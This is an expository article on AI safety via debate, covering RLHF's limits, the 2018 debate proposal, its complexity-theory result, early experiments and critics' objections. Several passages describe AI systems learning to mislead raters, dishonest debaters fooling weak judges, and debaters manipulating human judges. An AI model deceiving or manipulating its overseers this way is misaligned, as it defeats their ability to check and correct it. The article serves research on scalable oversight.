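# AI safety via debate, from the 2018 proposal to the empirical revival

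## The problem debate was meant to solve

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check by themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue against each other in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy.

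The proposal belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce, limited, or less capable than the system it supervises. This difficulty arises from the usual practice of training models on human judgement.

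### Training from human feedback

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such comparisons into a training target. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

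In the standard method, the reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers fit the model so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher, people should prefer it in about 88% of comparisons. Because the scores are fitted only to preferences, the truth of an answer affects its score only to the extent that the people comparing answers could recognise it.

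RLHF works well where people can recognise a good answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build InstructGPT, and people preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times its size. Alongside RLHF, developers now use a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where answers can be verified, as in much of mathematics and programming. For a great many other questions, the only available check is somebody's opinion of the answer.

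### A long report with one bad number

One task Irving and colleagues mention is a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the policy in which a central bank buys bonds on a large scale to push down long-term interest rates. Suppose a model writes the summary, and on page 61 it credits the British programme with an effect that a study measured for the American one. The study and the number are both real, the surrounding prose is good, and the report's conclusion depends on the misattributed effect. A rater with an hour to compare this report with a duller one that has the number right misses the error and picks the first. The reward model is trained on that choice, and the next round of training makes reports like the first more common.

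Such flaws occur in practice. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers in them were real values reported against the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched for each number somewhere in the agent's own files passed almost all of them. Careful reading is also slow. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five specialists rank AI-written research reports three at a time. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, and the specialists agreed with one another only 55% of the time.

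Raters' mistakes are systematic, which makes them more harmful than random mistakes, which would tend to average out over many comparisons. Raters mark down the errors they notice, so training removes those errors and leaves the ones they miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that pressure to win human approval has the same effect on AI-written safety research, concentrating the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Irving, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, is a co-author.

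It is harder to say how strong the effect is in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish between an answer's correctness, its approval by a person with limited time, and its score from the reward model. Training directly raises only the score. Their raters had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After RLHF, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

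Those figures have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the code and found that the reward model scored arguments about a story without access to the story. The model in training was given only a fragment, which in roughly 86 to 88% of cases was too short to determine the answer. When they reran one setting with full stories, a newer model and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the old truncation, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the rerun shows that much the same training taught the model to answer correctly only when both it and the reward model had the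 full story.

Votes from real users suggest a similar gap between whether an answer looks right and whether it is right. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on answers that cite web pages. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that supported the claim beside them were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations had almost as strong an association (0.273). This is a correlation, and the voters were members of the public asking their own questions. Researchers seem more discerning. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, found that its voters favoured citations that were relevant and correctly placed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed those votes and found that voters preferred fewer citations from a wider range of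 sources. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, raters with doctoral training marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

Human feedback fails only where a task is too hard for the particular person judging it, given the time and sources that person has. Raters with more expertise can judge harder tasks, and better tools also help. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that an AI annotator with fact-checking tools matched the correct labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But a person who relies on a machine's check still has to decide whether to trust it.

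### Three levels of difficulty

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what the human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image or steering a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are beyond a person's ability to perform but easy to judge, so they suit training on preferences. Irving and colleagues give the example of a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body, where nobody could work the joints by hand but anyone can see whether the robot lands. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after hearing it explained, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. The report on quantitative easing is in this group.

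An obvious fix is to train a system to point out flaws as well as give answers. Such a critic could direct the rater to page 61. But the critic also learns from the rater's approval, and an invented flaw may persuade the rater as well as a real one. Someone then has to check the criticism, and then the reply to it. "AI safety via debate" (2018) takes this regress to its limit, a debate in which each side attacks the other's arguments until the judge has enough information to decide.

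### How the game works

In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. Their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the debater who said the most useful true things. If the answers are long reports, the debaters show the judge only the passages in dispute. For example, one debater might claim that page 61 of the other's report misattributes the report's central estimate. If the other denies it, the first can produce the relevant table from the cited study. The judge then has to compare only one sentence with one table, which takes a minute or two.

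The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If the game could reward both, they could collude by backing up each other's falsehoods. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium of the debate game, both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

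"AI safety via debate" proposes getting near an equilibrium through self-play, in which a model trains by competing against copies of itself. Self-play had already produced programs stronger than any human at Go and chess. It is useful because the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so a beginner only has to beat another beginner, and the task gets harder as the model improves. It also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which the proposal needs because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

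Debates are needed only during training. Afterwards, the model can answer users' questions directly. A person doesn't have to judge every training debate either, because a reward model can learn to predict human verdicts and replace the human judge most of the time. Debate therefore keeps much of the RLHF training process, but people evaluate debates instead of answers alone.

### What a limited checker can settle

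The 2018 paper describes the gain from adding an opponent in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose a checker is limited to polynomial time, meaning that its working time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that this checker can settle alone, such as whether a given number is prime. NP is the class of questions where a single helper can prove a "yes" to the checker. For example, finding a divisor of a very large number may be hopeless, but once the helper names one, the checker can confirm it with a single division. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a limited amount of memory, however long it runs. These are also the questions the checker can settle by watching two all-powerful helpers argue for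 opposite answers. One example is who wins from a given position in Go when the number of moves is capped.

P is contained in NP, and NP in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe the three classes are different, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues compare P to the tasks people can demonstrate and NP to the tasks people can judge, and they prove that debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE. They present the comparison as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and no trained model plays perfectly.

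### Amplification and multi-agent debate

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand a related proposal called amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, passes these to the current model and combines its answers into a better answer, on which the model then trains. Their main change was to let an opponent choose which part of an answer to examine, instead of relying on a person's subquestions.

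The word "debate" also refers to a separate line of work, usually called multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often finishing with a majority vote. The aim is a more accurate answer, and the models are typically of similar ability and free to agree. No weaker judge supervises them, so a good result does not show that a person could oversee a more capable system, which is what the 2018 proposal was meant to make possible.

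### An outline, 2018 to 2026

- **2018.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei publish the proposal, with one small experiment on images of handwritten digits.
- **By 2020.** Debates between people at OpenAI run into obfuscated arguments, long arguments for a false claim whose error neither debater can locate.
- **2021–2022.** Little new work on debate appears, while RLHF becomes the usual way to train language models for public use.
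- **2023.** Michael and colleagues introduce consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single model argues to the judge for an answer, right or wrong, with no opponent.
- **2024.** Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues test debate with language models as debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up the experiments of 2023 and 2024: judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues publish new formal guarantees the same year.
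- **2025.** Theorists propose prover-estimator debate, a protocol aimed at obfuscated arguments, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that rests on debate.
- **May 2026.** *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* asks whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for training. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing protocols, debate among them, cannot yet combine many pieces of uncertain evidence that share the same assumptions.
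- **October 2026.** *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for human judges on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and mixed results when weaker language models do the judging.

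## The 2018 case for debate

Debate can only work if honesty is the best way to win and training finds the best way to play. Irving and colleagues supported the first condition with a thought experiment about a holiday, a theorem from complexity theory and an experiment on handwritten digits. They relied mostly on the record of programs that had taught themselves games such as Go to support the second.

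### The game and its central claim

Two debaters receive a question, give their answers and take turns making statements, then a judge picks the winner and the debaters receive a zero-sum reward. The question can also be what an AI system should do next. MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* gives the example of a system that defends against hackers. A second system argues with it about whether an action is wise, while a person follows the exchange. Training such a system takes one debate per action, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones.

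The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave an example of why lying in a debate might be harder than refuting a lie. Two people who knew quantum computing debated whether quantum computers can quickly solve every problem in NP, before a judge who did not know the field. A debater who lies about what NP means loses immediately, because the opponent can point to the definition on Wikipedia. A more careful liar gets the definitions right but claims that quantum computers can solve all these problems quickly. The opponent then asks for an algorithm. Nobody knows of one, so the liar must either admit to having none,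 which probably loses the debate, or invent one. An invented algorithm contains a mistake somewhere, and the opponent can keep asking about the details until the dispute comes down to some algebra that the judge can check. The liar has to keep every statement consistent with the facts, because the opponent needs to find only one that isn't.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues use an example to explain how a short debate can settle a large question. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, but the judge can't tell from her answer whether there is a better destination. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate stopped there.

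Suppose the judge can always say which of two destinations is better. Then two statements are enough to find the best destination in the world. If Alice names any other place, Bob will name a better one and win, so her only safe opening is the best destination. The judge only has to compare the two places they name.

But the judge may overlook something when comparing two places. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali before Alice's objection and sure of Alaska after it. The debate therefore continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels confident sooner.

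This debate leaves out most of what one could say about the question, such as how good Bali's beaches are or how warm Alaska gets in summer. The possible points and replies form a tree that branches at every statement. If there were ten sensible options for each statement, a six-statement debate could go a million different ways, and the judge would read only one of them.

That one line is informative because the debaters chose it. Bob raises the objection he thinks is most likely to defeat Alice's answer, so if she can answer it, she can probably answer his weaker objections too. Alice chooses her replies the same way. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving says that if strong debaters pick the most doubtful step each time and never reach a false one, the judge can trust the whole tree. People already reason this way about Go. An amateur can't evaluate two professionals' moves,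 but can watch them play and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

The rules differ from those of an ordinary discussion. If Alice responded to her opponent's suggestion of Bali by switching her own answer to Hawaii, she would lose, even if Hawaii were the best destination. Changing one's mind is reasonable in conversation, but Irving and colleagues are interested in fully trained debaters, who should have opened with their best answer. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose credit for every point they leave unanswered.

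Debate can shorten long chains of reasoning in a similar way. If an argument has a thousand steps, Alice can state what it has established after five hundred. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they divide that half again. After about ten divisions, they disagree about a single step.

All this depends on the debaters being very good. Irving's example in the interview is a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. Alice says there are none and challenges Bob to point to one. If Bob can't find the only black swan, he can't refute Alice's false claim, and the judge sees the same debate they would see if the claim were true.

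### The theorem

To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that outputs yes or no. H can settle questions in P by itself and questions in NP with one helper.

Now suppose Alice and Bob debate a question q. Alice wants H to say yes and makes a statement x. Bob wants it to say no and replies with a statement y. Alice can win exactly when the following is true:

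There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

In the holiday example, x is a destination, y is a rival destination, and H says yes unless the rival is better. If the sentence is true, Alice names an x that no reply defeats. If it is false, every x has some reply that defeats it, and Bob gives that reply. So under perfect play, Alice wins exactly when the sentence is true.

Another round adds another pair:

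There is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ such that, for every y₂, H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = yes.

Questions about Go have this form. The first player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the first player wins. Two debaters can settle who is winning by playing the game out, and the judge only has to check that the moves were legal and count the score.

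Debate with a fixed number of rounds can settle the questions at one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. The proof takes two lines because it relies on a textbook theorem that every PSPACE question can be written as a chain of alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers. Irving and colleagues add that two perfect debaters, with H as the judge, determine whether the chain is true.

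### Counting primes

Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven. Since the true counts add up to six, at least one of hers is wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

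| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts for the two halves | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to claiming that 9 is prime. The judge checks and finds that it isn't, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she would still have ended up with a false claim about a single number. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no half with a false count to name and would have lost.

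For the numbers below 2^1000, the same debate takes 1,000 halvings. The judge does some addition at each stage and checks one number at the end, which is easy for a computer. But Alice needs the true count to be sure of winning, and Bob needs the true counts for the halves to know which one to attack. The fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps, which no computer could carry out.

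### What the theorem assumes

The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identifies this assumption as a limit of the original framework, since an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to defend a true answer.

The judge in the theorem is slow compared with the debaters but never makes a mistake. The judge can also be chosen to suit the problem, because the theorem shows only that for every problem in PSPACE, debate works with some polynomial-time judge. Human judges are not chosen this way, and the proof does not show that people are good enough. Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' own abilities limit what debate can do. They leave to experiments the question of whether people are above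 that level.

The theorem therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that a system trained on a weak judge's verdicts could reliably answer questions much harder than those the judge can check. This is possible because a weak judge can reward correct answers to very hard questions if the debaters are good enough.

The 2018 theorem lets the judge read the whole debate, which could be very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge can settle the same questions while reading far less. The number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the original judge would have performed. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the new judge checks only that step. If the calculation uses about a million elementary logical operations,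 the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to locate the step and three to check it. The proof still assumes that the debaters are all-powerful.

### Convincing a judge who sees six pixels

In 2018, AI systems were more capable than people on few tasks, and language models could not yet hold a useful debate. Irving and colleagues therefore gave their debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater ability. This was the first use in debate research of an information asymmetry, a set-up in which the debaters can see a text or image that the judge cannot.

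The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They stopped training the judge before the debates, because training it alongside the debaters would have required giving it the right answers, which a supervisor lacks in the cases debate is meant for.

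Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. In the main version, the dishonest debater had to precommit by naming its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. The debaters took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose pixels that made the digit look like something else. The judge then scored both digits based on the revealed pixels, and the digit with the higher score won.

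Irving and colleagues used untrained debaters that chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that turn out well. The debaters ran 10,000 trials before each move and could query the judge during them to find out exactly how it would react. The dishonest debater tried all nine wrong digits for every image, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for honesty only if all nine failed. They averaged each game over three runs to reduce the noise in the search.

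| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues suggest in OpenAI's announcement that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. They suspect this is because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater could easily have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow it.

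The honest debater's advantage was much smaller without precommitment. The judge chose among all ten digits at the end, any wrong choice counted as a win for the dishonest debater, and the dishonest debater could change its lie as the pixels appeared. When the honest debater moved first in a four-pixel game, it won only 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge did with random pixels. Moving second helped, because the second player could respond to what the other had revealed.

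Precommitment helps because the honest debater knows which lie it is facing and can reveal different pixels against each one. Having the judge compare two digits instead of ten would not help by itself, because the honest debater wins an image only if the true digit beats all nine alternatives. If the pixels were the same each time, this would be as hard as making the true digit the judge's first choice out of ten. Precommitment also appears in the holiday example, where Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through. The 88.9% figure is therefore the share of images on which the honest debater beat every lie, not the accuracy of a judge who sees one set of six pixels.

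Irving and colleagues had one debater lie to test whether honesty was the best strategy. If an honest debater beats every possible liar, a debater trained to play perfectly should become honest. The experiment is good evidence that honesty had an advantage in this game against opponents that searched hard for a way to deceive the judge. Since nobody trained the debaters, it gives no evidence about whether training would make them honest.

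### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people and ordinary language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the human judge doesn't. The debaters can say anything and can draw rectangles to show the judge where something is, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater can also reveal one pixel of the photograph during the debate.

The threat of revealing one pixel lets the debaters establish the colours of many pixels without showing them. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

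Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing that it shows a dog, can't accept this, so he says the green is a blade of grass and the dog is playing on a lawn. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she draws. Bob now needs another lie that fits both his first one and the rest of the picture. Eventually they disagree about a pixel that Bob can't plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it.

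People at OpenAI played this game informally, and the honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues give no figures and left formal experiments for later. According to OpenAI's announcement, people find it hard to make up a detailed lie, so to be fair to the liar, the players usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. Some of the honest player's advantage may have come from this difficulty with lying, which a capable AI model might not share.

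### Why self-play might find honest play

Even if honesty is the best strategy, a training process might not discover it. Irving was confident that it could, partly because of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He says in the Future of Life Institute interview that he had been considering how to train a system to explain its answers, and then another to explain the explanations, with no obvious place to stop. AlphaGo's success led him to the idea of having each system look for flaws in the previous one's output. This turned the sequence into a two-player zero-sum game, a kind of game that machine learning already played very well.

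Two-player zero-sum games also have a theoretical advantage. If such a game is small enough to write out in full, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Nobody knows an equally efficient method for games with more players, or for games in which the players' interests partly coincide. In debate, both players also see the question and everything said so far, which makes it more like Go than poker.

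The hope is that when a debater gives a false answer during training, its copy will sometimes find the flaw and be rewarded for it. Since both use the same network, the debater that lies also gets better at detecting lies, and lying is rewarded less. If the central claim is true, false answers lose more often than true ones, and training makes them rarer. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while producing a statement. This should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though perhaps still hard to prove to the judge.

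Irving, Christiano and Amodei also hoped debate would not make models less capable, since developers will be reluctant to use a safety method that does. Debate doesn't restrict how a network is built, and a strong model might look for objections to its own views even without this training, because doing so is a good way to think. But they had no proof that self-play would settle on honest play, and they worried that debaters could become honest, forget how to expose lies and then start lying again.

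### Choosing what to argue

In actual training, both debaters would choose their own answers, so nobody would assign one to lie. This is an important difference from the experiments and from a courtroom, where each lawyer has to argue for a client. Developers therefore don't have to reward a model for deceiving people or decide in advance what counts as deception. The judge can also penalise a misleading statement once the opponent exposes it, even if the debate then ends without answering the original question.

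Some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence, any of which an opponent could attack as inconclusive. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge, and that the idea needs testing.

Some questions will be too hard to settle. A debater may then say so, and the judge should reward this, but only if the debater can defend the claim against its opponent. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, not even one that the judge finds hard to weigh against it.

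Irving and colleagues use a long board game to show how a debater could justify a claim of ignorance. Suppose a debate can last only 100 moves, but the losing side of the game could hold out for longer. Alice claims that the game can't be decided within that limit. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled. Otherwise, Alice has justified her claim.

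The judge has to set the right standard for claims that nobody can know the answer. If these claims win too easily, debaters will make them every time and the method will be useless, though developers would at least notice. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater confidently answers a question it should have called unsettled and its opponent can't win by pointing this out.

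## The first objections, 2018 to 2020

Irving and colleagues themselves raised many of the objections to debate, in a section of their paper headed "Reasons to worry". Readers added others on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. In 2019, two researchers published a mathematical model of debates in which the truth can lose. Together, these critics made six main objections.

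### 1. Judges may believe what they want to hear

Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might have no successful argument against a false statement the judge already believes, because the refutation could depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. People are also prone to belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether they believe its conclusion instead of whether the conclusion follows. For example, it is easy to accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since cats also need water and aren't flowers.

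Irving and colleagues replied that people may already judge well enough, and that developers could help them if not. Several judges could vote. Developers could also give more weight to the better judges, since psychologists had used tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness to partly predict who would show belief bias. Practice or different instructions might help too. If people still judged some kinds of question badly, it might be enough to identify those kinds and not rely on debate for them. But skilled debaters would learn to influence judges' biases, which would favor true answers only if biases are easier to weaken than to strengthen.

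A capable AI system might also manipulate the judge, for example by talking them into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough. If debaters can only make short statements, an attack would take several, and the other debater could win by pointing it out before it was finished.

In the online discussion of Irving and colleagues, one reader noted that to counter Alice's manipulation, Bob has to know about the same weakness in the judge, recognise that Alice is exploiting it and convince the judge in time. Nobody knows whether this is possible for every human weakness. The paper also suggested that developers might notice a debater learning to manipulate judges because it would start winning every time it went first. The reader replied that some attacks might work only on certain topics. A judge susceptible to conspiracy theories, for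 instance, might be vulnerable only in debates about history or current events. One of the paper's authors answered that he was "not sold on debate" as a defence against such attacks, and that short statements help but don't solve the problem.

### 2. The rules may not favour the truth

In *Thoughts on AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Gordon Worley objected that debaters can't change their answers, so a debate can end without the best answer either of them has thought of. *AI safety via debate* relies on fully trained debaters to open with their best answers, but Worley thought debate would need to be part of a larger process that lets debaters improve their answers.

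In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of debate to study when its rules reward true answers. In the simple version they analyse most closely, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the value of some function f of those features. Both debaters know all the features. They give their answers, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. Debaters gain nothing by lying about a feature, because the judge can check it.

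The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is. After the last argument, the judge calculates an estimate, E, which is the average value of f across all the worlds that fit the revealed features. If Alice answered a and Bob answered b, Alice's score is:

|E − b| − |E − a|

Bob's score is the negative of hers, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, which it is only if all four of its bolts are sound. Each bolt has an even chance of being sound, and in this case all four are. Alice says the bridge is safe (1), Bob says it isn't (0), and each can make two arguments.

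- Before the debate, the judge's estimate is 1/16, the chance that four bolts are all sound.
- Alice reveals two sound bolts, which raises the estimate to 1/4.
- Bob reveals the colour of the bridge and the name of its architect, which leaves the estimate at 1/4.
- Alice scores 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, and Bob wins with a false answer.

Bob only has to avoid helping Alice, who needs four arguments to prove her case and has two. He doesn't need any evidence against the bridge. Perfect players would foresee this and both answer 1/4, although the true value is 1.

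Kovařík and Carey prove that debate in this model always leads to the truth if each debater can reveal every relevant feature without the other's help. If each debater has even one argument too few, the error can be the largest possible on the scale.

However, the judge in this model naively treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them strategically. A more suspicious judge would ask why Bob talked about the colour of the bridge, and would conclude that he had no unsound bolt to show. The debaters also can't make general claims. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, Alice could say that all four bolts are sound, and Bob would have to name a bad one for the judge to check. Kovařík and Carey themselves say that such claims seem critical to debate's success. Their result is therefore a stronger objection to debates in which each side only presents evidence than to the 2018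 proposal.

Two other kinds of question cause trouble in the model. If the question is whether the number of sound bolts is odd, the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until the last bolt is known. Either debater can keep it there by withholding a bolt, unless the other has enough arguments to reveal all four. If sound bolts are rare, the judge becomes confident after each argument, then changes sides when the next sound bolt appears. The second kind of question allows distractions. Bob might reveal that the bolts came from a batch recalled for rust, and Alice would have to use an argument to show that the builders had treated them. Some accusations take several arguments to answer, and the debate may end before Alice can return to her own case.

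Developers could detect some of these failures. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since a debate isn't working if the judge is still changing sides at the end. Kovařík and Carey suggested checking whether the result depends on who speaks first. This second check would expose many unstable debates, but not the one about the bridge, where Bob wins in either order.

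The model gives better results when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Their effects on the judge then add up, and each debater does best by presenting its strongest evidence. But the judge still goes wrong if one side has much more unpresented evidence than the other when time runs out. For example, a true answer supported by a hundred small pieces of evidence can lose to a false one supported by two striking pieces.

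The 2018 paper proposed dealing with weak evidence by having debaters state their confidence in each point. A reader in the online discussion found a problem. Suppose Alice makes ten points and is overconfident about as often as she is underconfident. Bob can pick five of them, spend twice as long on each as Alice did, and attack the one where she was most overconfident. Alice could defend herself by showing that she had reasoned well in the time available, but the judge would need to know what good reasoning under time pressure looks like. One of the paper's authors was fairly optimistic that a rule change could fix this.

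Irving and colleagues had also found that their halving method for long chains of steps doesn't work on a simulation in which each step involves chance. In a simulation of an economy, Alice could choose a little bad luck for every month. Each month would look plausible, so Bob would have no false step to point to, but together the months would produce a depression that almost never happens. Bob could sometimes find a statistic that drifts too steadily to be chance, but Irving and colleagues doubted that he always could and left the problem open.

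### 3. An honest debater may be unable to find the flaw

No real debater has the unlimited computation that the 2018 theorem assumes. In the debate about prime numbers, if Alice invents a total and Bob lacks the computation to count the primes himself, he may lose despite suspecting that her total is wrong.

A similar problem came up in the online discussion when one reader asked why companies choosing between two suppliers don't already make them debate. Another answered that each supplier knows things about its own product that its rival can't check, so both have a reason to lie. AI debaters would start with the same information, but they can create private information by computing. Before the debate, Alice could run a long calculation that Bob hadn't run, then say whatever she liked about the result.

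The proposal offers some protection because the debaters share a network and can read each other's activations. One co-author doubted that sharing a network would do much to even out their abilities, because a model may still be better at arguing one side of a question than the other. He was more hopeful that reading activations would reveal a subtle flaw that the opponent had put into an argument. But this helps only if the opponent's network contains information about where the flaw is. By 2020, debates between people at OpenAI had produced obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater knows where the flaw is.

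Limited computation also weakens the general case for honesty. The theorem describes perfect play, which real debaters will only approximate. Irving and colleagues hoped that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't mislead the judge on purpose, though they admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". In the discussion, Irving added that it was important to know whether debaters might tend to give the same answer even when it was slightly wrong.

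### 4. Training may not lead to honest play

Irving and colleagues had no theory showing that self-play would settle on honest play, and they feared that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. Developers can sometimes prevent such cycles by having a model play against older versions of itself, so that it keeps meeting opponents that lie. DeepMind did this for the first version of AlphaGo but didn't need to for later versions. Irving and colleagues gave no guarantee that training against older versions would work for debate.

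A debater that expects to lose also has a reason to gamble. Go players who are behind often start a large fight, because losing by more is no worse for them. A losing debater might look for an unusual but correct argument, which would be useful, or try a bold lie. The judge could discourage bad gambles by giving each debater a score between −1 and 1 instead of just naming a winner, although scoring is harder for the judge.

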